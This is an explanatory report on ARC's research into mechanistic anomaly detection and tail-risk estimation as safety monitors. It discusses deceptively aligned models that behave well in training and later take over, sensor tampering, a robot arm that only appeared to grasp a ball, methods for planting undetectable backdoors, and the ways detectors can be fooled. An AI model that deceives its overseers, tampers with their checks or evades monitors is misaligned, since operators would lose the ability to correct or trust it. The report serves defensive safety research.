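# Mechanistic anomaly detection and tail-risk estimation as stand-alone safety tools

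## The research plan behind the two methods

Mechanistic anomaly detection and tail-risk estimation are proposed methods for catching dangerous behaviour in an AI system that ordinary testing would miss. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output when the system produced it through a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted examples. Tail-risk estimation estimates the probability of failures too rare to observe just by running the system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, designed both as parts of a larger plan for getting AI systems to reveal what they know.

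Both methods are meant for neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs score well. While processing an input, a network computes further numbers, called activations. Developers can read all these numbers and still not know why the network gave a particular output, so they mostly judge it by its outputs on test inputs. This kind of testing can miss a bad cause behind a good-looking output, as well as bad outputs on inputs that nobody tried.

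### The diamond in the vault

Christiano set out the first method in November 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, using the example of a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts very well what they will show over the next hour. The owner could use these predictions to keep only the security plans after which the diamond still appears on camera. A plan can pass this test because the diamond stays where it is, or because someone takes it and either tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake in its place.

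A small version of this has already happened. Eric Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, described a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera from another angle would expose that trick, but a far more capable system might find ways around any oversight people build.

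A model that predicts the camera images this well probably represents, somewhere in its activations, whether the diamond is really there. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where humans cannot check. Training the model to answer questions about the diamond may not solve this problem, because people can label only the cases they understand. In those cases, a model that reports the truth gives the same answers as a model that reports what a human observer would believe. Their answers differ when tampering is good enough to fool the observer, and ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the lack of such training examples as a key difficulty of ELK.

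Christiano addresses this problem by asking why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in situations where the diamond appears safe because it is safe. The reason might be that the model simulates light bouncing off atoms that stay in place from one video frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image does not change, but that reason no longer holds because the atoms moved. Even a replica correct down to the last atom would not restore it. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot shift them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to put everything back. If a robber could somehow act so that the diamond stayed on camera for the normal reason, Christiano thinks it plausible to say that the robber had not stolen it.

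### Explanations that nobody has to read

The plan depends on what "reason" means. ARC wants a formal explanation of why these particular weights, run on this distribution of inputs, produce this behaviour. A looser explanation is that the model predicts a stable diamond because training rewarded it for matching reality, and real diamonds are stable. That is equally true of the honest prediction and the tampered one, so it can't distinguish them.

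Such an account cannot be a proof, since nobody expects to prove that a complicated physical simulation keeps its diamonds in place. ARC settles for a heuristic argument, a reasoned but unproved estimate that can be revised when someone points out new structure. The usual starting point is the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both true, where each variable is true half the time. Treating the two pairs as independent gives an estimate of $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$. The observation that both pairs contain $x_2$ is a very small explanation, and it raises the estimate to the correct $\tfrac18$.

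For a large network, the explanation might be as big as the network itself and just as unreadable. ARC accepts this because an algorithm would use the explanation, and no person would need to follow it. Most researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, look for explanations that people can understand. Christiano argued in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) that this is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all. Dropping the requirement also allows the search to be automated. With a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks candidates against it, a computer can search for explanations much as training searches for weights.

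### Anomaly detection, formally

Let $f$ be a function that combines a model with some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will look safe. Let $D$ be the trusted distribution, on which the outputs are right for the intended reason. The value $f(x)$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}_D[f]$ as $x$ ranges over $D$, and an explanation accounts for that variation. Given a new input $x^*$, mechanistic anomaly detection asks how much of the deviation

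$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$$

the normal reasons account for, and how much comes from something new.

A real network will have many reasons for any one behaviour, and a few of them may be bad even on carefully chosen data. In the simplest case that ARC considers, $N$ separate reasons produce the behaviour with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, and people are confident that the bad ones make up no more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of the total. Any set of reasons $S$ with

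$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

could then be the full set of good ones. For a new input the detector assumes the worst. Among all the sets that satisfy the inequality, it takes the one that explains least of what the model did on $x^*$, and if that set leaves the behaviour unexplained, it raises a flag.

Suppose nobody tried to take the diamond in 95% of the trusted cases where it looks safe, a guard stopped the thief in 4.5%, and tampering made it look safe in 0.5%. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, an explanation must cover at least 99% of the effect. An explanation that omits tampering covers 99.5%, so the detector flags any new case that depends on tampering. An explanation that omits the guard covers only 95.5%, so the detector treats rescues by the guard as normal. But if the guard had accounted for only 0.4% of the trusted cases, the detector would flag those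 rescues too.

Ordinary anomaly detection tests the item itself. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC described a factory that rejects any widget whose measurements lie several standard deviations from the average. ARC wants to apply this kind of test to the model's reasoning instead. If a model has learned to add and is then given larger numbers than it ever saw in training, the input is unusual but the mechanism is normal. An innocuous input from the middle of the trusted distribution can also trigger an abnormal mechanism, and a filter on inputs would not flag it.

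Looking for outliers among the activations is far easier than finding explanations, but Neyman gave two reasons why it might fall short. First, a simple outlier test weights every direction in activation space equally, though some directions affect the model's behaviour much more than others. Second, the sign of an anomaly may be a nonlinear combination of activations, such as the product of three, which a linear test would miss. Neither reason shows that outlier detection fails on real networks. That needs to be tested experimentally, and much of the practical value of anomaly detection depends on the result.

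### Tail-risk estimation, formally

For the second method ARC imagines an AI engineering assistant $M$, which reads a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. Some actions must never occur in the real world, and ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for these: destroying all life on Earth qualifies, while a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, bad as it is, does not. A catastrophe detector $C$ is a classifier that labels an action 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. Tail-risk estimation, which ARC also calls low probability estimation, is the task of estimating

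$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

for a chosen distribution of inputs $D$, when this probability is too small to measure by plain sampling.

If $C$ were fast, developers could run it on every output and block the bad ones, but ARC assumes it is too slow for that. In ARC's default design, a weaker model that people trust does the checking. This model has much more time to think, can question $M$ about each part of the proposed action and run its own experiments, and flags anything it cannot understand.

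David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, illustrates the problem with sampling in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025). Suppose there is enough computing power to run $M$ and $C$ on 10,000 inputs, and no catastrophe occurs. The true rate might be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion, and the test can't show which. Knowledge of the network's structure could help. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one in a million chance, multiplying the probabilities gives $10^{-18}$. ARC points out that about three million samples would be enough to reach this estimate, compared with roughly $10^{18}$ for direct sampling. Exact answers are infeasible to compute in general because the problem is at least NP-hard (no known method solves every case in reasonable time). ARC hopes for estimates good enough to distinguish a model that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe from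 one that never does.

The estimated probability of misbehavior can also be used in training. A red team normally searches for individual inputs that make a model misbehave. With a working estimator, it could search for a distribution of inputs on which the estimated probability is high. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate without anyone having found a specific bad input.

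### Deceptive alignment

Both methods mainly target deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Testing is a weak defence against such models because they aim to behave well when tested.

Filan gave Xu a simple example. A model plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and it checks the date each day. Training never runs past day 40. Xu answered that any honest account of the good behaviour in training must include the fact that the date check always came out the same way. On day 50 it comes out differently, so the account no longer applies, and the detector can raise a flag before anyone knows what the model is about to do. The operators could then shut the system down and retrain it on that case, though Christiano conceded that a shutdown may itself be disastrous when the stakes are high enough.

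Tail-risk estimation targets the same model in a different way. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests will occasionally miss one and act on its real goals. These mistakes may be far too rare to observe, but they still give the model a higher probability of catastrophe than a benign model has. ARC expects the difference to be large, because complicated catastrophic actions don't happen by accident. Jacob Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure is very rare on today's inputs but would become common once the inputs changed.

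In ARC's full plan, the two methods also support each other. The catastrophe detector $C$ may be less capable than the model it checks, in which case the model could learn to fool it. ARC would therefore add an anomaly detector $A$, which outputs 1 when $C$ reports "no catastrophe" for an unusual reason, and train the model to minimise the average of $\max\{C(M(x)), A(x)\}$. If anomaly detection never works, tail-risk estimation will miss any kind of catastrophe that $C$ misses.

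### Three steps and six ways to fail

In December 2022 Christiano divided the plan into three steps: formalise what an explanation is, find explanations for the important behaviours of trained networks, and check whether a given instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress on formalising and checking within six months, and considered finding explanations the main technical risk.

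Formalising the two methods has been slow. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, online by June 2026, an ARC researcher calls the estimates that ARC wants "mechanistic" but says ARC has no clear definition of the word. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Anomaly detection is even less well defined, since nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. The essay lists it as an optional part of a plan that now centres on estimating the probability of catastrophe. This report calls this problem *failure 1, no definition*.

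Even with a definition, someone would still have to find the explanations, using an amount of computation developers will accept. Christiano hoped this would take no more computation than finding and running the network itself, so that the search could run alongside training. A network with 175 billion parameters might need an explanation of up to the same size. But explanations can be much larger than the thing they explain. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, takes perhaps 200 bits to describe, while some regularity in it might make sense only in terms of a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano's partial answer was that a pattern that matters must turn up often, so a search that uses as much computing power as the model should find it too. He offered this as a plausible conjecture, without proof.

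Cryptography supplies a harder case. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, which is *failure 2, no affordable search*. ARC therefore now wants to watch training and record structure as it forms. The problem might also be worse than a failed search. If no efficient method could learn to tell tampering from safety even with perfect labels, then in ARC's view the model does not really "know" that it is tampering, so there is no knowledge to elicit.

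Checking can also fail by flagging honest behaviour, which is *failure 3, the false alarm*. Suppose the trusted data contain no robberies, and the AI then stops a real robber with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence as if it were tampering. Christiano recognised this problem from the start and proposed using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After an honest defence, the camera image and the plate reading have the same cause, the diamond's presence, whereas after a theft they result from two separate acts of tampering. Matolcsi doubts that this makes the method work. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) he discusses a related proposal, which removes some of the AI's actions and checks whether the sensors then contradict each other. An honest AI that protects the cameras from a robber's tampering would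 fail that test, because removing part of its defence would leave the robber in control of some cameras but not others.

A detector can also err in the other direction, because a deceptive model may turn on its operators for its usual reason. Matolcsi observes that such a model did whatever would bring it power in the long run all through training, and that the betrayal is another instance of this. This is *failure 4, the familiar motive*. Christiano hoped that a good explanation would draw finer distinctions. In training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In a betrayal, that decision changes. But the more finely the explanation divides reasons, the more harmless novelty the detector will flag. Fixing failure 4 therefore tends to make failure 3 worse, and nobody has shown that any setting avoids both.

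Tail-risk estimation doesn't require judging individual cases, so it avoids failures 3 and 4 unless it uses an anomaly detector to protect $C$. But it is vulnerable to *failure 5, the blind detector*, in which $C$ has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions, and a deceptive model that can identify those actions will look benign. Even a small chance of recognition would be enough to make the risk estimate higher than for a benign model. $C$ may also mistake harmless actions for catastrophes, and if it does so often, those errors can hide the rare slips that would reveal a deceptive model.

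The last problem, *failure 6, the wrong distribution*, lies in the choice of $D$. Matolcsi retells Christiano's old example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. A red team that cannot factor the number can include the factors in its distribution only with astronomically small probability, so its risk estimate will be just as small. More ordinary triggers also cause problems. If a model misbehaves only on prompts that are untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, the risk depends on how often users write such prompts, which researchers cannot learn by studying the weights.

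### The uses that Christiano named in 2022

Christiano wrote that, apart from the complete plan, he was also excited about experiments, partly because they might yield a "pragmatic approach" that works on realistic large networks even if it does not scale indefinitely. ARC listed three kinds of problem to try.

The cleanest test case is backdoor detection. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has built into a model, and a trigger is the input feature that sets it off. The experimenter trains a model to do a task on clean data and to give large outputs on a second, "backdoor" dataset. The detector then receives the model, the clean data and a new input with a large output, and must decide whether the backdoor caused that output. The model has two different mechanisms by construction, so it is easy to tell whether a detection method works, and the experiment can be run on a very small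 model. To make the task hard, the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor after the defender has committed to a detection algorithm. Christiano said that if the defender could reliably win that game, he would change his mind about how well anyone can distinguish mechanisms inside a model. He also distinguished this task from the much harder one of inspecting a model for backdoors without ever seeing a trigger.

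The next test cases are behaviours that an ordinary language model can produce in more than one way. For example, a character in a story might get a factual question wrong because the model has not learned the answer, or because it represents the character as ignorant or lying. The test is whether a method given many examples of one kind can pick out the other. Such cases are messier than backdoors and closer to what ARC ultimately cares about.

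The third group is toy versions of ELK. In one, a Game of Life grid has two sensors, and in the training data a single travelling pattern always sets off both, 200 time steps apart. The detector must flag cases where two separate patterns happen to produce the same timing. ARC expected these problems to be easy as instances of ELK, because training a classifier to tell the cases apart should work, but hard to solve by anomaly detection alone.

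Christiano also considered what would remain if the search for explanations failed but the rest of the plan succeeded. ARC would still have methods that find explanations in practice, though not in the worst case, and a precise goal against which interpretability researchers could measure their progress. Matolcsi, who is much more pessimistic about the plan, sees a similarly modest role for tail-risk estimation. Developers could use the estimate as a score to reduce during training, without claiming that it is a true probability, and he thinks far simpler tools than ARC's might be enough for this.

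These uses differ in how many of the three steps they need. A solution to ELK that holds for any network, however capable, needs all three. A backdoor detector only has to separate two mechanisms in one network, and it needs none of the steps if a crude statistic on the activations can do that. To assess a practical use of the two methods, we therefore need to know whether it requires all three steps, only one, or none, and which of the six failures it still faces.

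## Theory of recognising an abnormal mechanism

Backdoor detection is the one use on Christiano's list that theorists can study without defining "reason". The attacker alters a clean function, so the defender only has to decide whether the clean version would have given the same output. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) turned that question into a game and proved when the defender can win.

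### The backdoor game

The functions in the game take a string of $n$ bits and return 0 or 1. Both players know the class $\mathcal{F}$ that the functions come from, for example all decision trees up to a certain size. The attacker knows the defender's method and moves first, choosing a clean function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$ and a distribution $D$ over inputs. Chance then draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$. Having seen it, the attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ such that

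$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

The attacker's function $f^*$ must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but agree with $f$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and draw labelled examples from it, then must say which case it is. A random guess is right half the time. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

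The random trigger makes defence possible. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take any two functions that differ on a single input and use either one as the original. The attacker must also choose $f$ before seeing $x^*$. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who saw $x^*$ first could pick the $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$, then an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on a different input. This would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, and the defender could do no better than guess.

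### Defence by relearning

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. A more flexible class has a higher VC dimension, and a learner needs more examples to pin down a function in it. For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

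$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

as the VC dimension grows, where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. Writing $d$ for the VC dimension, their proof gives a defender who wins with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$, and an attacker who holds every defender to at most $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, or to a coin toss if that is higher. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in 100,000, the defender can guarantee 98.5% and nobody can guarantee more than about 99.95%.

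The defender can win without examining how the function works. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ labelled examples from the function, 20,000 in this case, and uses them to predict the output on the input being checked. A sample of that size contains no altered points with probability at least 4/5. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output. If the function class is so flexible that the examples don't determine the output on that input, the vote can't show whether the output was altered.

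The predictor in this proof takes exponential time, but a faster learner can replace it for some classes. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, under any distribution, with high probability and small error. Every such class is efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time detector reaches confidence $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below some fixed inverse polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. The converse fails, at least when programs may consult a shared random function. Some classes are then infeasible to learn but easy to defend, because the defender can read the function's description and check whether it treats the input as a special case.

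It is doubtful that relearning would catch a deceptively aligned model. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats the deceptive model as $f^*$, an imagined cooperative model as $f$, and an input that triggers betrayal as $x^*$. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If the deceptive model misbehaved often relative to one over that number, training would probably remove the behaviour, so it is fair to assume that $\varepsilon$ is small enough for detection to be statistically possible. But the relearning defence works by drawing samples that miss a randomly placed trigger, whereas a deceptive model chooses when to betray by careful reasoning. The retrained models might also turn out deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

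### Defence by reading the mechanism

Decision trees allow a defence much closer to what ARC has in mind. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branches left or right on the result, and outputs the value written on the leaf it reaches. Suppose $D$ is uniform, the trees have at most $s$ leaves (with $s$ polynomial in $n$), and $\varepsilon < \delta^2/s^2$. Then a defender wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ by counting the distinct bits that the tree tests on its way to the leaf, and flagging the input if

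$$2^{-\text{depth}} \le \frac{\delta}{s}.$$

This takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other examples.

For example, with trees of at most 16 leaves, 20-bit inputs and 90% confidence, the threshold $\delta/s$ is 1/160, so the detector flags any input whose path tests eight or more bits ($2^{-8}$ is 1/256, while $2^{-7}$ is only 1/128). Suppose the clean tree outputs the input's first bit. The attacker may change the answer on fewer than $\delta^2/s^2$ of all inputs, which is one in 25,600. One such attack uses a tree that compares the first 15 bits with the trigger's, one after another. If a bit differs, the tree stops and outputs the input's first bit. If all 15 match, it outputs the wrong answer. This tree has 16 leaves and errs on one input in 32,768. The detector flags the trigger, whose path tests 15 bits, and passes every input to the clean tree, which tests only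 one.

The attacker cannot avoid detection by building the trees differently. If the trigger's leaf were at most seven tests deep in both the clean tree and the backdoored one, at least $2^{-14}$ of all inputs would reach the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. The backdoor would change the answer for all of them, and one in 16,384 is more than the attacker may alter. So at least one of the two leaves is more than seven tests deep. In the clean tree, at most 1/256 of random inputs reach any one leaf that deep, and at most 1/16 reach any of 16 such leaves, so the deep leaf is nearly always in the backdoored tree. The same bound keeps false alarms on clean trees below 10%.

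Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the function computes its answer. It relies only on the fact that rare behaviour in a small tree requires a rarely used path, so it needs no theory of explanations.

Other kinds of function lack this property. Thomas Read found a counterexample among Boolean formulas, which combine input bits through AND and OR gates. His formula computes

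$$f^*(x) = (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge \dots \wedge x_{n-1}) \vee (x_{n-1} \wedge x_n),$$

which differs from the clean function $x_{n-1} \wedge x_n$ on a single input, all 1s followed by a 0. Written out as above, the formula gives the backdoor away, since the first bracket is true on the trigger but on only one random input in $2^{n-1}$. Read rearranged the same function so that every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. A detector that checks the gates one at a time then sees nothing unusual on the trigger. Neyman's worry that the sign of an anomaly may lie in a combination of activations is therefore justified for at least some functions. How often trained networks hide a trigger in this way is an empirical question, which the later experiments on implanted backdoors address.

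### Where no efficient defender can win

The defender's prospects are worst with polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that this class is not efficiently defendable, given two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. The second is that there is efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling circuits so that no efficient algorithm can determine which of two circuits with identical behaviour was scrambled.

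The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input, and obfuscates it. To plant the backdoor, the attacker "punctures" the key at $x^*$, so that it still gives the right bit for every other input but reveals nothing about the bit at $x^*$. The attacker then hard-codes the wrong bit at $x^*$ and obfuscates the result. The defender has the circuit and even the trigger, but the wrong bit looks as random as the right one, and the obfuscation hides the special case. As a result, no polynomial-time method of detecting the backdoor does more than negligibly better than guessing.

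If the assumptions hold, this rules out a fast detector that works on every possible network. One could still work on the networks people train, since ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a construction. But ARC points out that trained networks are already obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers can read little from their weights.

Two mechanisms might also be impossible to tell apart even if nobody has hidden them. Christiano's best candidate, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, comes from number theory. Fermat's test for whether a number $n$ is prime picks a random $a$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561, because of a series of coincidences among their factors. Someone who knew only this test could not distinguish the two reasons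 for passing. Mathematicians only found better tests in the 1970s, and Christiano sees no obvious way to derive them automatically from Fermat's.

He knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms lead to the same output and no efficient test separates them. Even so, he saw only about a 20% chance that a general theorem, strong enough to rule out sensor tampering, guarantees that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently. If some can't be, anomaly detection would fail as a complete solution. Most other approaches to alignment would also be undermined, since no amount of understanding helps if no efficient test exists. The problem is less serious for a practical monitor, because only the mechanisms it encounters need to be distinguishable.

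### Finding a backdoor in a model at rest

Unlike the defender in the game above, an auditor who inspects a model before anyone uses it does not get to see the trigger, which makes the task much harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company could plant a backdoor and later sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

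"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible digital signature, and a valid signature overrides the normal answer. If one-way functions exist, an auditor who can only query the model cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original classifier. This version is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

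The second construction is undetectable to such a reader, but only for a narrow type of model. In a random Fourier features network, the single hidden layer has random weights and training adjusts only the output layer. The company can plant the backdoor by tampering only with these random numbers, while using the correct data and algorithm. Assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard in the worst case, no efficient auditor can tell the resulting network from one without a backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. There is a similar backdoor for a simple network with a more common type of unit. It is an open question whether such a backdoor would survive further training of the hidden layer.

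These theorems limit how well an auditor can find a backdoor before its trigger arrives, but leave open whether a monitor can recognise the trigger when it does. Goldwasser and colleagues give a partial defence for that moment, which is to average the model's answers over copies of the input with random noise added. If the true function and the data are smooth enough, this cancels any backdoor that depends on changes to the input much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare larger changes, and stronger noise makes the model less accurate. Monitoring still has an advantage over auditing, because a monitor could catch an attack even when an auditor may be unable to certify the model as clean. However, the monitor has to act in time, since its first evidence arrives together with the attack.

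### How the backdoor got there

Both impossibility results assume an attacker with a lot of control, who either writes the function directly or supplies the randomness for training. Many real attacks instead rely on data poisoning, in which the attacker adds bad examples to the training set. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of such examples gains no advantage from cryptography. To install the backdoor, the training run must learn the rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

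Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, 10,000 poisoned triggers gave the attacker 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

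Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples in which the trigger is active, but ARC's detector gets only a trusted set, which by design contains none. Deceptive alignment also involves no poisoner, so the theorem does not settle whether a network could hide that kind of trigger from its developers.

For deceptive alignment, ARC's answer to obfuscation is to watch the network as it trains. Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that whenever the model learns a new fact, the same fact is added to the advice that ARC's estimator uses. If the model later plans a catastrophe that depends on chemistry unknown to any human, the estimator has that chemistry in its advice too and can detect the danger. Winer thinks it likely that all such facts can be collected during training.

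The circuit construction gives this idea some support. A defender who had seen the original key before the attacker punctured it could compute the correct bit at $x^*$ and see that the circuit's answer was wrong. But a record of training does not always contain such evidence. In the second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the tampered random numbers still look random after the company reveals them, so the bank would have to supply its own random numbers, which is possible for a developer training its own model but not for a firm that downloads a finished one. Winer also admits that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning learned structure into advice.

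A defender who has no theory of explanations can still use some methods from the theorems. Relearning works without any view of the mechanism if the function is learnable and the trigger is effectively random. Checking for rarely used paths works if the model's structure forces rare behaviour to use them. Neither method has a guarantee for large neural networks, so trust in a detector for those networks has to come from experiments.

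### Harmless novelty

In the game, every harmless input comes from the same distribution $D$ that the defender can sample. A deployed system also receives harmless inputs unlike any in its trusted set, so the theorems put no limit on failure 3, the false alarm. In Matolcsi's example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and no trusted case involved nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm, shoots down the attackers, and lets the diamond drop back into place. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can draw a boundary that accepts this defence and still rejects tampering with the cameras.

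ARC gave two replies besides its proposal to add a second sensor. First, an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms may still perform far beyond human level, because a mechanism can stay the same while the plans that use it become too complex for people to follow. Second, if the aim is only to catch deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have someone review it. The second reply is more useful for a stand-alone monitor, though it depends on how many alarms the operators can check. Matolcsi expects an alarm whenever the robber brings a somewhat different drill, while his former colleagues expect only very strange events to trigger one. He acknowledges that they can hardly settle this while nobody has an algorithm to test.

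### A slow model that defines the right answer

ARC often avoids the problem by studying a special case that it calls safe distillation. Developers have a trusted but very slow model $T$. They train a faster model $U$ to do the same tasks, and worry that $U$ will give good answers only during training. An anomaly is any case in which $U$'s answer differs from the one $T$ would have given. The detector has to identify these cases in about the time $U$ takes, without running $T$.

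This gives the defender an exact standard, much like the clean function $f$ in the backdoor game. Harmless novelty also doesn't matter, because a surprising answer counts as normal if $T$ would have given it too. The task looks possible in principle because $U$ learned to solve the same problems, so its activations may contain the information needed to predict $T$'s answer.

That information is hard to find. The rough plan was to match parts of $U$'s computation to parts of $T$'s, and Matolcsi thinks this is hopeless in the worst case. For example, suppose $T$ plays chess by searching every line of play to the end, while $U$ is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine which parts of the exhaustive search would match $U$'s activations, or how a match would reveal that $U$ had played badly on purpose. If $T$ can also search the web or consult people, an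 explanation of why the two agree must include facts about what is on the web. The slow model determines what counts as an anomaly but does little to help anyone detect one quickly.

### Half-finished tampering

ARC's proposal to remove some of the AI's actions and check the sensors for contradictions needs no comparison with past cases. It relies on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to look inconsistent. If an AI guards the diamond honestly and half of its actions are removed, the robber may succeed, but all the cameras will show an empty vault. If the AI instead tampered with two cameras, removing its tampering with the second leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty vault. The detector would try various subsets of the planned actions on the predictor and flag the plan if any subset produced contradictory readings. The nanobot defence could pass this test even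 if it were unlike any earlier defence.

Apart from the robber who tampers with the cameras himself, the main problem is delegation. If an AI hires people to do the tampering, the hiring is a single action. Removing it prevents all the tampering, not just part of it, so the sensors never disagree. ARC hopes to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as the step in which the hired people reach the second camera, but nobody has worked out what such a deletion means. An explanation of an honest defence also includes the fact that gravity is constant, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the predicted camera images would still agree if that fact were deleted. The number of subsets of actions also grows exponentially, though he expects an efficient search could get around this.

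A stand-alone tool could use most of this approach without ARC's theory. Developers can randomly delete parts of a plan, or add noise to a model's activations, and look for contradictions in the model's predictions. Matolcsi considers such experiments very promising and sees no clear connection between them and the search for formal explanations.

### The schemer's usual reason

The remaining objection is failure 4, the familiar motive. A schemer (a deceptively aligned model) acts on its usual motive when it betrays its operators. Matolcsi adds that the model may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training. In that case, even the trusted set contains examples of the behaviour the detector should flag.

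Christiano hoped that a good explanation would expose the schemer's changed decision. Decision trees show that this requires rare behaviour to leave a trace in some rarely used part of the computation. Rare behaviour must leave such a trace in a small tree, but no single gate shows one in Read's formula. A schemer might check on every input whether it is still in training, so that the same mechanism runs each time and only the result changes. A detector would have to distinguish that result from all the other quantities that vary between inputs. Christiano and colleagues hope that a mechanistic defence could do this, but they have few examples of such defences to build on.

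None of ARC's replies has resolved failure 1, the lack of a definition. Winer reported in June 2026 that there was still no well-defined conjecture. He wrote that he could not begin to say how the method would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) still believes that explanations will eventually let developers define goals by the causes of what they observe. ARC has done little on this recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the harder problem. In the comments, he describes a substitute that avoids the word "reason" and instead uses an estimator to predict how likely an investigation of a given incident would be to find something horribly wrong. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the takeover would also fool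 the investigators.

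## Theory of estimating rare failures without sampling them

Tail-risk estimation is better defined than anomaly detection. Once a developer has fixed a model, a catastrophe detector and a distribution of inputs, the probability of catastrophe is a definite number, so any estimate of it has a definite error. It is still an open question whether anyone can compute a good estimate with less compute than it would take to get one by running the model.

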